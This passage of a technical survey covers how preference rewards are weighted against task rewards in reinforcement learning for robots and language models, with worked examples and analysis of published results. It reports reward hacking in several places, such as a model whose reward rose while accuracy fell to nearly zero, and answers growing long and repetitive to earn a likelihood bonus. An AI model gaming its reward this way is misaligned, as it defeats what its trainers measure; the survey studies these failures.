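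The best range depended on the training problems. A range of 0.05 worked best for easily checked problems, where wider ranges added noise, while 0.1 or 0.2 did better for a mixture, where the verifier rejects many answers. Spreading scores among the rejected answers mattered more than spreading them among the accepted ones. With only the rejected answers spread out, accuracy was 61.4 on easily checked problems and 68.4 on the harder ones, against 59.4 and 62.2 in the comparison run. Most of HERO's benefit seems to come from giving rejected answers partial credit. An engineer who wants human preferences to decide between correct answers would rely on the spread among accepted answers, which contributed less here.

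### When every answer is wrong

The gate protects correct answers only if the group contains some. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that every sampled answer from a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed on 46% of the problems in MATH, a standard set of competition problems, and 83% of those in DAPO-MATH, a harder set. After one pass of training, the shares were still 40% and 78%. A 7-billion-parameter model had nearly the same shares.

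In such a group the preference reward alone determines the updates, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels α for the same reason that λ cancels. Suppose four rejected answers have evenly spaced scores and α = 0.05. Their rewards run from −0.05 to 0.05, and after division the best one has an advantage of 1.16, as it would with α = 0.2. In a mixed group with two accepted and two rejected answers, the best accepted answer gets only 0.95. The model would therefore be pushed harder towards the highest-scoring wrong answer than towards a correct one. Without the division, the best rejected answer in the first group has an advantage of 0.05, and the best accepted answer in the mixed group has 0.55.

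Tao and colleagues do not state whether their version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Weighting a problem by 1.9 multiplies every reward in its group by 1.9, and the standard deviation too, so the division would cancel the weight. Yet adding the problem weights raised accuracy by 1.2 points on easily checked problems and 3.8 on HardVerify-Math. Unless the improvement was noise, the training either left out the division or applied the weights to the advantages afterwards.

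When the verifier finds both right and wrong answers in a group, VeriGate trains on its verdicts alone. To learn from groups in which every answer is wrong, Agrawal and colleagues add a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning and is used only for these groups. Each step receives the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps. The algorithm then normalises these sums within the group, and the researchers prove that this cancels their scale and any added constant. This removes one way to hack the reward, but it also means that no weight limits the reward model's influence. The proof does not cover a model that pads its answers with extra steps, which raises the sums if step scores are positive.

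The researchers report that average accuracy on six benchmarks rose by about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger. Their measurements also show a danger, because the process reward model had sole control most often where it was least reliable. It separated right from wrong answers reasonably well on MATH problems but much worse on DAPO-MATH.

How much this matters depends on what the second reward measures. A score for sound reasoning can lead a model from a poor attempt to a better one, but in a group where every answer is wrong, a score for pleasant writing would train the model to write pleasant wrong answers. An engineer using a reward for pleasant writing can give all wrong answers the same reward and apply preferences only among correct ones, so that all-wrong groups produce no update from either reward. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing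 Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026), which deals with agents that work through many steps, instead lets process rewards separate attempts with the same outcome.

### When the verifier rejects correct answers

A gate makes the verifier's mistakes harder to correct. Tao and colleagues tested several checkers on 750 answers to problems whose solutions are hard to compare. The strictest checker recognised 10% of the correct answers. It rejected f(x) = 2x because the model had put the formula in a box. The best checker, a version of a program called math_verify, recognised 68% and accepted no wrong answers. Another version recognised 39%. The paper's tables list the better version as the one used in training, but its appendix lists the other, so it is unclear how many correct answers HERO's gate rejected.

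HERO gives a correct answer at most 0.05 if the verifier rejects it, while the worst accepted answer receives 0.95. In the mixed group from the last example, with division, the better of the two rejected answers has an advantage of −0.78 and the worse one −0.95. Even if the better one is correct, training makes it much less likely. The reward model can help more when the verifier rejects the whole group, because a correct answer may then score highest and get a positive advantage. This could explain why scores among the rejected answers were so useful.

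Letting the reward model overrule the verifier also has a drawback. With a low threshold, HERO's reward model accepted 92% of the correct answers but also 46% of the wrong ones. When the researchers trained on hard-to-check problems using only that reward, the average reward rose from below 5 to above 40 within 150 steps, while accuracy on a standard test fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero.

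A better verifier deals with the problem directly. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) used a language model to compare answers with references, and one such model gave the correct verdict on 95% of 168 difficult cases. Training with a strong model as verifier helped most when the answers were hard to check. A better verifier may still not replace the second reward. Tao and colleagues also trained with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a pass-or-fail verifier and reached 58.1% on easily checked tests and 62.5% on the others, about 4 points below HERO on both.

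### A floor under the task return

A gate compares individual attempts. Constraints work on averages, and they also suit task rewards that vary continuously. The engineer sets a floor d and looks for the policy with the highest preference return P among those whose task return T is at least d. The usual method, Lagrangian relaxation, turns this into a weighted sum whose weight adjusts itself:

combined reward = preference reward + μ × task reward

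μ ← max(0, μ − η(T − d))

The step size η sets how fast the multiplier μ changes. μ rises when the task return is below the floor, because T − d is then negative, and falls when the return is above it. Papers on constrained learning usually write the multiplier as λ, but here λ is the preference weight, which equals 1/μ because μ multiplies the task reward.

Suppose the undiscounted task reward is 1 for a trip that reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, and the engineer requires a 90% success rate. With μ = 4, η = 5 and a measured success rate of 70%, the update gives μ = 4 + 5 × 0.2 = 5, and λ drops from 0.25 to 0.2. If the success rate then rises to 94%, the next update lowers μ to 4.8. The engineer chooses a success rate, which is easier to explain than a weight and determines the right multiplier.

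One trip in ten can still fail under this floor, and the failed trips may be the ones people like best. Training may also meet the floor only on average. In the earlier example of four policies, a floor of 7 keeps μ near 1.5, and training alternates between B and C because no weight selects D. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) updates the multiplier more slowly than the policy, so the policy can adjust to each new weight.

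Robots also fall below the lower limit on task reward at the start of training, before they have learned the task. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) sets such a limit while minimising a cost, and notes that the limit's multiplier grows during this phase and can make learning unstable. It therefore rescales the reward and cost terms to keep their total bounded. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the multiplier on a constraint that the agent never met grew without limit until the value estimates diverged and performance collapsed. Making the weights add up to 1 prevented this.

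The 2021 experiments also show why the task needs its own constraint. An agent had to navigate an arena while obeying several behavioural rules. When all the rules applied at once, it learned to obey them but failed entirely at navigation. When the researchers added a minimum success rate as another constraint, the agent learned to navigate the arena while obeying the rules.

An engineer can reverse the roles and maximise task return subject to a minimum level of human approval. *Multi-Preference Actor Critic* (2019) does this with several kinds of preference, such as staying close to demonstrated behaviour. λ is then the constraint's multiplier. It rises while the agent violates a preference by more than the permitted amount and falls to zero otherwise. This protects the preferences, so it suits a rough task reward better than an authoritative one.

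### Where the floor comes from

Choosing a floor can take as much tuning as choosing a weight, because a limit in the units of a learned score is no easier to interpret than λ. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) trains a language model to be helpful while keeping a learned measure of harm below a limit. The multiplier rose while the model exceeded the limit and fell once it complied, all within 20 training steps. A looser limit made answers both more helpful and more harmful, and the researchers settled on 1.495 because it balanced the two well.

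Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, derive the floor from a second policy. Their method, HEPO, combines the task reward with a hand-written heuristic reward that encodes how people think the task should be done. One policy trains on the heuristic alone. The other trains on

(1 + μ) × task reward + heuristic reward

and must earn at least as much task return as the first. Dividing by 1 + μ gives λ = 1/(1 + μ), so λ starts at 1 if μ is 0 and falls to 0.25 at μ = 3. Unlike the basic method, HEPO never removes the task reward when the floor is met. The policies collect half the data each and both learn from all of it, so the second policy needs no extra experience.

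Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on 9 simulated robot tasks from one benchmark and 20 two-handed manipulation tasks from another. It made better use of the benchmarks' carefully engineered heuristics than ordinary PPO. When non-experts wrote the heuristics, PPO often failed, while HEPO could still reach the task performance obtained with expert-written ones. Lee and colleagues also found that methods guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, such as potential-based shaping, often did worse than training on the heuristic alone.

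These heuristics were written to help with the task, but a preference reward for comfort or style might not be. A policy trained only on such a reward might stand still and earn no task return. HEPO's floor would then be zero and would not protect task performance. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) instead sets the floor at the best achievable task return. Nobody knows that value in advance, so the method estimates it by also training a policy on the task reward. This is safer when the task reward is authoritative, but the preference reward can then affect only the choice between policies that tie on the task.

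### Constraints in group-relative training

Dividing by the group's standard deviation interferes with the multiplier. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) shows that when GRPO adds the rewards before dividing, each component's real weight is its multiplier times its own standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation of the sum. Suppose the task reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, the preference reward has a standard deviation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. With a multiplier of μ = 2 on the task reward, both have a real weight of 0.71. Doubling μ to 4 raises the task reward's weight only to 0.89 and cuts the preference reward's to 0.45, so it weakens the preference reward more than it strengthens the task reward.

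Girgis and colleagues instead standardise each component before adding, as GDPO does, with multipliers that sum to 1. This also helps in groups where all the answers have the same task result, because raising the task's multiplier from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the preference multiplier from 0.5 to 0.1 and reduces its influence accordingly. They tested the method in a grid where 20% of the squares were lava and the agent had to recharge a battery, with a 1% limit on each kind of violation and 512,000 training episodes. They also tested it on a driving benchmark and on mathematical reasoning. In all three settings, the method kept to the constraints better than the alternatives and performed the task at least as well. They concede that standardising the components separately no longer exactly optimises the original constrained objective.

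*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) omits the division to keep the original objective. Its agents may exceed their budget in at most a set share of attempts, and each budget has its own multiplier, which rises while agents overspend more often than that. Omitting the division preserves the meaning of the multipliers, but the engineer must again watch the scale of each reward.

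### Strict priority

Lexicographic ordering gives one reward absolute priority, just as alphabetical order compares first letters before second letters. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) defines the goal as a policy that maximises the first reward and, among the policies that do so, maximises the second. A gate applies the same idea to single attempts. A floor on task return is more permissive because the agent may give up any return above it. With the earlier four policies, strict priority selects A, while a floor of 9 allows B. Strict priority also works without knowing what task return is achievable, whereas no policy can meet a floor set too high.

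With continuous returns, exact ties are rare, so the algorithms use a tolerance, τ. One version estimates the task return of each action, keeps the actions within τ of the best, and chooses among them by preference return. The losses of task return can add up over an episode, but Skalse and colleagues prove that the total is eventually at most τ/(1 − γ). For the robot that receives a reward of 10 at its goal with γ = 0.99, waiting one step reduces the return by at most 0.1. With τ = 0.1, waiting is always allowed, and if people prefer a stationary robot it may wait forever. This is consistent with the bound, which is 0.1/0.01 = 10, the whole reward. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, also report that earlier methods of this family could fail to reach the goal.

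A second version by Skalse and colleagues does not use tolerances on single actions. It optimises the first reward and records the level reached. It then optimises the second reward while keeping the first above a floor, set at the recorded level minus a small tolerance. This is the Lagrangian method again, but with a floor obtained from training.

Skalse and colleagues compared both versions with three constrained algorithms in three simulated environments, running each algorithm ten times. Safety came first and performance second. In a large grid with unsafe squares, the action-based version was the safest but never earned any reward, while two floor-based versions were about as safe as most of the constrained algorithms and earned the most. At a busy road junction, no algorithm learned to avoid collisions better than an agent acting at random, but the lexicographic ones still improved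 on the second reward, which the researchers regard as failing gracefully. If the task came first and human preferences second, a robot that failed this way would be pleasant to people but never reach its goal.

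## Task success and human preference measured in robot experiments

In theory, raising λ never lowers the best policy's preference return and never raises its task return. Few experiments measure both human approval and task success, which is necessary to test whether they follow the same pattern. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) covers robots that learn from the people they work alongside. Most of the studies it reviews measured only the robot's task performance, while one measured people's trust and another their sense of safety.

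Two simulation studies measured both task success and human preference. Ding and colleagues compared robot hands before and after training with an added preference reward, and an off-road navigation study trained robots at two values of λ.

### Seventeen tasks for a pair of robot hands

Ding and colleagues started with 20 tasks and dropped three that the hands could hardly ever complete. On the other 17 they repeated the same cycle four times. First they trained ten policies per task, with a term in the loss that pushed the policies apart. Without that term, policies from different random seeds tend to end up with much the same movements, which leaves people little to choose between. Five people then compared 1,000 pairs of videos, at 10 to 20 seconds a pair, and answered "left", "right" or "not sure". The researchers retrained the reward model on all the answers so far and fine-tuned the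 policies on

task reward + α × c × preference reward

Here c is the size of the average task reward, which the algorithm tracks during training, so λ = α × c. The reward model's final layer keeps its output between −1 and 1. With α = 0.2, the value used in one test, the preference term can add or subtract at most a fifth of the average task reward at each step.

Each answer applied to a whole attempt, which the researchers cut into overlapping windows of eight frames. This turned 1,000 answers into 100,000 to 200,000 training examples without adding human judgement. If a rater chose an attempt because of one graceful catch, the reward model also learned to score highly the windows from that attempt in which the hand did nothing interesting.

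To measure human approval, the same five people compared the tuned policies with the originals, in 500 trials for each row of the table.

| Comparison | Preferred tuned policy | Preferred original | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks, after one cycle | 25.1% | 22.2% | 52.7% |
| Training tasks, after four cycles | 35.7% | 13.4% | 50.9% |
| Four unseen tasks, after four cycles | 24.9% | 13.0% | 62.1% |

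The lead in the first row is 2.9 points, which could easily occur by chance in 500 trials. After four cycles the lead is 22.3 points, and 73% of the raters' definite choices went to the tuned policy. The 11.9-point lead on unseen tasks suggests that the reward model had learned something about hands in general. However, the four unseen tasks were similar to the training tasks, such as catching a pen instead of another object.

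These figures show that the tuned hands suited the five people who had trained them. Other people might judge differently, and the five sometimes disagreed with each other. The raters judged which movement looked more human, regardless of what happened to the object. In one unseen task, catching two balls, neither version ever succeeded, yet the raters preferred the tuned hands in 25.0% of trials and the originals in 14.8%.

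### Where the lost success came from

Average task success on the 17 training tasks was 0.55 for the original policies and 0.47 for the tuned ones. On the unseen tasks it was 0.48 and 0.47. Ding and colleagues had expected some loss, because the preference reward restricts how the hands may do the task. There were large differences between tasks, as this selection shows.

| Task | Preferred tuned | Preferred original | Success, original | Success, tuned |
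|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 74% | 0% | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| HandOver | 55% | 3% | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| DoorOpenOutward | 48% | 15% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| ShadowHand | 31% | 7% | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| CatchOver2Underarm | 26% | 26% | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| GraspAndPlace | 26% | 29% | 0.82 | 0.61 |

ShadowHand, the only one-handed task, accounts for about two fifths of the total loss. Without it, average success falls from 0.53 to 0.48, a loss of 5 points instead of 8. The ShadowHand result is also suspect, because the paper gives the original policy's success as 0.98 ± 0.94 over ten seeds. If the average is 0.98 and no seed can exceed 1, the standard deviation can't be above 0.1. Either the number is a misprint or the score for this task is not a share of successful attempts.

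Success on the other tasks also varied a lot between seeds. A standard deviation of 0.27 is typical, so with ten seeds on each side, a difference of about 0.12 between two averages could be chance. The loss on CatchOver2Underarm is exactly that size. Across all 17 tasks, success fell on 11, rose on 4 and stayed the same on 2. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would occur about 12% of the time. Some of the loss is likely real, but 8 points is a rough estimate of it.

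On the unseen tasks, the original policies trained for 50,000 episodes, and fine-tuning added 20,000 more. Success rose slightly on two of the four tasks, but the extra training may be as good an explanation as the preference reward.

All the tasks used the same reward model and the same formula for the weight, but success and approval both rose on the pen task, while on GraspAndPlace success fell and approval did not improve. A natural grip may be a good way to take the cap off a pen. In other tasks, an ugly finger position may have helped the original policy succeed, so correcting it reduced success. With only about 30 approval trials per task, the results for individual tasks are too uncertain to settle this.

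On four tasks, Ding and colleagues also tried replacing the preference reward with penalties that need no human feedback. These penalized joint torque and energy use and were scaled to the task reward. Average success was 0.71 for the original policies and 0.69 with the preference reward, but only 0.45 with the penalties. The penalties made the fingers stiff, and the hands never opened the bottle. The movements looked no more natural than before, with fingers still twisted or overstretched. The test used only one pair of coefficients, so smaller penalties might have done less harm.

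### A higher preference score without the task

The preference score is the total reward the reward model gives a behaviour. It is easy to compute, so researchers often report it in place of human approval. Ding and colleagues first checked that the two agreed by ranking ten sets of policies on two tasks, both by preference score and by new human comparisons. The rankings broadly matched. They also dropped tasks where the score and human judgements disagreed. But these policies existed before anyone trained on the reward model, and training favours behaviour that the model scores highly, including behaviour no rater has seen.

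The researchers used the preference score to test the weight. On a few tasks they changed α, and they also fixed c at 1 so that the weight no longer followed the task reward. A smaller α with a varying c usually gave the highest task success, while the preference score stayed fairly high. A badly scaled preference reward lowered success. No one compared videos from these runs, so they show how the weight affected the task but not how much people approved of the behavior at each setting.

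In another test, Ding and colleagues removed the task reward altogether and relied on a KL penalty to preserve the skill. A KL penalty is a cost for moving a policy's action probabilities away from those of a reference policy, here the original one that could already do the task. The agent trained on

preference reward − β × log(new probability / original probability)

where the probabilities are those of the action taken. Language-model training often uses this form. With β = 20, the hands reached a higher preference score than under the combined reward, but their task reward was very small and did not recover during training. Larger values of β gave similar results. Under the combined reward, both the task reward and the preference score rose.

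The penalty probably failed because it measures how much behaviour changes, not the consequences. If a finger closes slightly late, the action probabilities hardly change, but the ball falls. The reward model could not compensate for this because it received no information about the ball.

*FDPP* (2025) found a similar problem when fine-tuning robot policies on a preference reward without the task reward. In a block-pushing task, a small weight on the KL penalty let the policy follow the preference reward but could sharply reduce task success, as the robot forgot what it had originally learned to do. A large weight left the behaviour almost unchanged. A KL penalty strong enough to limit the damage therefore also limits how far people's preferences can change the behaviour.

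### An off-road robot at two preference weights

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, varied λ and measured task success and human approval at each value. Their simulated robot had to cross open ground to a goal without hitting obstacles. The task reward included a large bonus for arriving, large penalties for colliding or leaving the area, and smaller terms for progress, closeness to obstacles and smooth control. The researchers collected 350 human comparisons, each between two runs with the same start, goal and obstacles. People chose a run and could also tick reasons, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness".

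The reward model received measurements such as progress, distance to the goal and distance to the nearest obstacle. Unlike the hands' reward model, it could therefore tell whether the robot was getting anywhere. Nayak and colleagues fitted it in four ways:

- to the choices alone, with the Bradley–Terry loss;
- to the choices and the reasons, so that the network also had to predict which reasons people had ticked;
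- to the choices with a regularisation penalty on large rewards and on sudden changes from one step to the next;
- to the choices and the reasons, with the same penalty.

They froze each reward model, normalised its output and the task reward, and trained robots at λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.2. Three annotators then compared pairs of runs without knowing which policy had produced each run. The next table gives task success and human approval. A run succeeded if the robot reached the goal without a collision. Human approval is the share of the annotators' choices that went to the robot trained with the preference reward.

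| Reward model fitted to | Success, λ = 0.1 | Success, λ = 0.2 | Approval, λ = 0.1 | Approval, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Choices, with penalty | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons, with penalty | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Doubling λ had a different effect in each row. With the plain preference reward, approval fell by 10 points and success by about 2. With the penalty added, approval rose by 13.5 points and success by 6.7. With both reasons and the penalty, approval rose by 12.8 points and success fell by 5, the trade-off expected from the theory. With reasons but no penalty, success also fell by 5 points, but approval barely rose.

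Knowing λ alone would not have been enough to predict these results. λ sets the relative weight of task return and preference return, but how much human approval comes with a unit of preference return depends on the reward model. The four models rewarded different behaviour, and differences in raw scale should not explain the gap between the rows, because Nayak and colleagues normalised every reward before adding it.

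### When a higher weight lowers human approval

In the first row, the preference score probably rose with the larger λ while human approval fell. If training works, a larger λ gives a policy with at least as high a preference return. Either training went badly at λ = 0.2, or the plain reward model mispredicted what people wanted and the larger weight made the robot follow those errors more closely.

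The way the reward model was fitted may explain why a penalty that entered the loss with a coefficient of only 0.001 had such a large effect, although Nayak and colleagues did not test this. They score a run by adding up its rewards with a reported discount factor of 0.9, so the first 22 steps carry about 90% of the weight in a long run, and step 40 counts for less than 2% as much as the first. The comparisons therefore provide very little information about situations that arise only later, such as squeezing past an obstacle halfway to the goal, and the network's output there could be almost anything. The reward model still scores those steps during policy training. A penalty on large and jumpy outputs would keep such errors small.

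The measured distances are consistent with the annotators' preferences. When λ doubled, average clearance from obstacles fell from 1.82 to 1.78 with the plain reward but rose from 1.80 to 2.05 with the penalty. With the penalty, the robot also took the longest paths, averaging 12.04, yet received the highest approval. The annotators seem to have valued clearance more than a short route, although both were among the reasons they could select.

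Held-out comparisons might not have revealed the faulty reward model. Nayak and colleagues kept 35 of their 350 comparisons for validation, so each one changes the measured accuracy by almost 3 points. These comparisons also came from the planners and policies that produced the training data, not from the robot trained on the reward.

### How much the off-road figures can support

The approval figures come from pairwise comparisons, but the paper does not name the policy each robot was compared against. It was presumably the robot trained on the task reward alone. If so, people preferred that robot to the one trained with the plain preference reward at λ = 0.2 by more than three to one. If it was a different policy, the approval figures can still be compared between rows, provided the same policy was used throughout.

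The samples seem small, since the success rates and their spreads match what two runs of 30 attempts each would give. For instance, the penalised reward's figures are 75.0% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points and 81.7% with 7.1, exactly what 22 and 23 successes and 23 and 26 successes would give. The rise in success from doubling λ would then be 4 extra successes in 60 attempts, which could easily be due to chance. So could the 5-point loss in the last row, which would be 3 fewer successes.

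The changes in approval are larger than the differences between annotators. With the penalty, approval was 68.3 ± 8.1% at the lower weight and 81.8 ± 4.1% at the higher one, where ± gives the standard deviation across the three annotators. This doesn't include random variation from training a robot or fitting a reward model. If each row uses one fitted reward model, as the paper's description suggests, a second fit to the same comparisons could give a different pattern.

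Two of the paper's tables also do not match. The first reports success rates of 67.5% for the task reward alone and 77.5% for a combined reward at λ = 0.2. None of the four results at λ = 0.2 in the second table is 77.5%, and no path length there matches the first table's 10.92. The first table seems to use a different set of runs, because neither 67.5% nor 77.5% of 60 attempts is a whole number. Comparing the 81.7% with the 67.5% and crediting the preference reward with the 14-point difference is therefore risky.

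The plain reward differs from the others in approval by at least 32 points at either weight, which is much harder to attribute to noise in the annotators' choices. This is the study's best evidence that the quality of the reward model matters more than changing λ from 0.1 to 0.2.

### Other experiments that changed the weight

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tried a wider range of weights and used brain responses rather than comparisons as the human signal. A person who sees a robot make a mistake produces a characteristic brain response that scalp electrodes can detect. A network estimated the probability of this response, and the simulated robot arm received 1 minus that probability as a second reward while it learned to move a can past obstacles. The task reward was positive only for success and penalised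 collisions.

Late in training, the arm never succeeded with the task reward alone. With the human signal at its default weight of 0.1, it succeeded in 39% of attempts, compared with 54% for an arm with a detailed hand-written reward. Kim and colleagues then tried weights of 0.4 and 0.7. The 0.7 weight gave the fastest learning and the highest return, a measure that combined success, collisions and closeness to an expert's path. They did not report success rates for each weight.

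Nobody judged the finished arm either. During training, the researchers replayed brain recordings from 12 people who had earlier watched a different, real robot. The experiment supports the narrower point that when the task reward is too sparse to learn from, a larger weight on a second reward can improve the task result, because there is no task performance to lose. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a low weight and raising it during training, but they did not test that.

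*OHP-RL* (2026) reports a test in which a physical robot had to press a bell. The preferences came from moments when a person stepped in to correct the robot, and they guided the policy directly rather than through the reward. With this guidance alone, the robot succeeded in 34% of attempts. Adding reinforcement learning from the task reward, with a constant preference weight of 0.5, raised this to 76%. The researchers concluded that a constant weight cannot balance human guidance against the robot's own exploration in every situation, and their full method adapts the weight. The experiment measured task success but not people's opinion of the result.

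Navigation studies often use a measured distance in place of human opinion. In *EnQuery* (2024), where the preference was to stay far from a person, the aligned policies with the highest rates of reaching the goal kept less distance from that person. Distance is easy to measure exactly, but using it this way assumes that people want as much distance as possible.

### When a preference reward raises task success

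Success rates mostly fell in the hand study, while the off-road robots with the better reward models succeeded at least as often as those with the plain one. The difference may be largely because the preferences overlapped more with the task in the off-road study. People there preferred robots to keep their distance from obstacles, and a collision counted as a failure. A robot that leaves more room has more margin for steering error, so it may well hit fewer obstacles. Raters in the hand study looked for natural movement, but a hand can move naturally and still drop the ball.

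*FDPP* supports this explanation in two block-stacking tasks. Fine-tuning on preferences alone raised the success rate and shortened the attempts, even though the agent no longer received the task reward. According to the researchers, the preferences closely matched the task's objective. The comparisons in Liu and Chen's feeding experiments also took the task into account.

Overlap also makes it harder to tell what the preference reward has added. If people prefer runs without collisions, and the reward model learns this, the robot receives a second penalty for colliding. Increasing the collision penalty in the task reward might have had the same effect without any human comparisons. To find out, Nayak and colleagues would have needed to train another robot on the task reward alone, with a stronger penalty for going near obstacles, and have annotators compare the two robots.

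## Adding preference rewards in language-model training

A robot's task reward is a score or function that exists before training begins, but a language model starts without one. It first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large collection of text. Later, a verifier can check its answers to some prompts, such as mathematics problems. The original objective to which a preference reward is added can therefore be text prediction or correctness, and the two need different protection.

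### Text prediction as the task reward

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a chosen style. People saw four continuations of a passage and picked the most positive one or, in a second task, the most vividly descriptive one. A reward model r learned from these choices, and PPO then trained the language model on

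r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here x is the passage and y the continuation. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to y, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives to it. The second term is the KL penalty described earlier. Splitting its logarithm gives

r(x, y) + β log ρ(y|x) − β log π(y|x)

The middle term rewards text that the original model would be likely to write, so it acts as the task reward. Since β multiplies the task reward, the preference weight is λ = 1/β. The last term favours variety because it falls when the model puts all its probability on a few continuations.

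The raters judged style, so Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty for another part of the task, keeping the continuations coherent and on topic. The penalty also kept the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores were valid.

The policy that maximises this sum gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the original model is 1,000 times as likely to write an ordinary continuation as a gushing, disjointed one, but the reward model scores the gushing one 1 point higher. At β = 0.2, the reward multiplies the odds of the gushing text by e⁵, or about 148, so the ordinary text is still almost seven times as likely. At β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the gushing text becomes about 22 times as likely.

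A reward for likely text can do harm if nothing rewards variety. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes a test in which a verifier checked whether answers obeyed set constraints. Accepted answers received a bonus that grew with the average log-probability of their tokens under a reference model. During training this average rose from −1.50 to −0.68, or from a typical token probability of about 0.22 to 0.51, while a score for answer quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became repetitive, since repetitive text is easy to predict. Only accepted answers could receive the bonus, so a gate like the one in Qwen2.5-Math would not have prevented this.

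Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the original model. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore set a target for the KL divergence, the average of log(π/ρ) over the text that the trained model writes, and let β adjust itself:

β ← β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

where e is the relative distance from the target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2. If the divergence is 12 and the target is 10, β rises by 2%. This works much like the multiplier that enforces a floor on task return, except that the engineer chooses a distance from the original model. The target was 10 for positive continuations, which were 24 tokens long. At that distance, the trained model gives each token it writes about 1.5 times the probability that the original model does.

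Raters preferred continuations from the model trained with 5,000 human comparisons to the original model's in 88% of cases for positive style and 86% for descriptive style. In a separate test that used an automatic sentiment score instead of raters, allowing a larger divergence from the original model raised the reward but made the text less natural, which is the trade-off that β controls.

### What the penalty could not prevent

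Ziegler and colleagues also trained models to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, using 60,000 human comparisons for each. They fixed β at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit, so λ was 10 and about 33 respectively. The models learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit.

Raters preferred the model's summaries to ones written by people in 84% of cases for news and 96% for Reddit, which worried the researchers. Copying kept the summaries accurate. In a check of 30 summaries from each source, 29 for news and 26 for Reddit contained only statements that the source supported. But the researchers had told raters to penalise inaccuracy and had not mentioned copying. Some raters probably checked for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm accuracy.

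On ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, the copying model scored 28.7 for news, below the 31.1 of a model trained on human-written summaries. Raters still preferred the copying model's news summaries in 80% of cases, but they chose the first three sentences of the source over those summaries 60% of the time.

A KL penalty would probably have done little to correct this, because a sentence copied from a newspaper is natural, coherent text. The penalty protects against text that the original model would rarely write, not against faults in what the raters rewarded.

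### The pretraining loss in InstructGPT

OpenAI met a different problem when it trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that a preference reward with a KL penalty made the model worse at several standard language tests. The researchers called this loss an alignment tax. They reduced it by adding the original text-prediction objective itself:

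average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))] + γ × average of log π(text)

The first average is over the model's answers to customers' prompts, and the second is over passages from GPT-3's original training text. ρ is a model already trained on example answers written by people. The researchers set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. Dividing by γ gives λ = 1/27.8, or about 0.036, but this isn't comparable to a robot's λ, because one term scores an answer and the other measures how well the model predicts a passage.

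The table shows results for the largest model (175 billion parameters) when the prompt included a few worked examples. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests whether the model can choose the most sensible ending to a passage. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Test | GPT-3 | Preference reward and KL penalty | Pretraining loss added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
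| DROP | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Adding the pretraining loss recovered all of the lost performance on two of the tests and most of it on the others, without changing raters' preferences much. Raters chose the finished model's answers over GPT-3's 85% of the time.

The researchers then tested whether a stronger KL penalty could also reverse the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model and no pretraining loss, they raised β as far as 2, a hundred times the usual value. Scores on both tests never fully recovered, and the preference reward fell sharply. When they varied γ instead, they found a value that reversed the losses on both tests and barely reduced the preference reward. A γ of 27.8 worked for models of every size.

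A likely reason is that the KL penalty compares the two models only on answers to customers' prompts. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' requests, so a skill like reading comprehension could get worse without much effect on the penalty. In the experiment with robot hands, a KL penalty failed for a related reason, because it measured how much the movement changed, not whether the ball fell.

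The KL penalty was still necessary with the pretraining loss in place, as human ratings of the answers were best at β between about 0.01 and 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. The pretraining loss doubled the training time because the researchers used eight times as many pretraining passages as answers. Its protection also weakened with longer training. When they doubled the number of answers used in training, the smaller model's scores on SQuADv2 and DROP began above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

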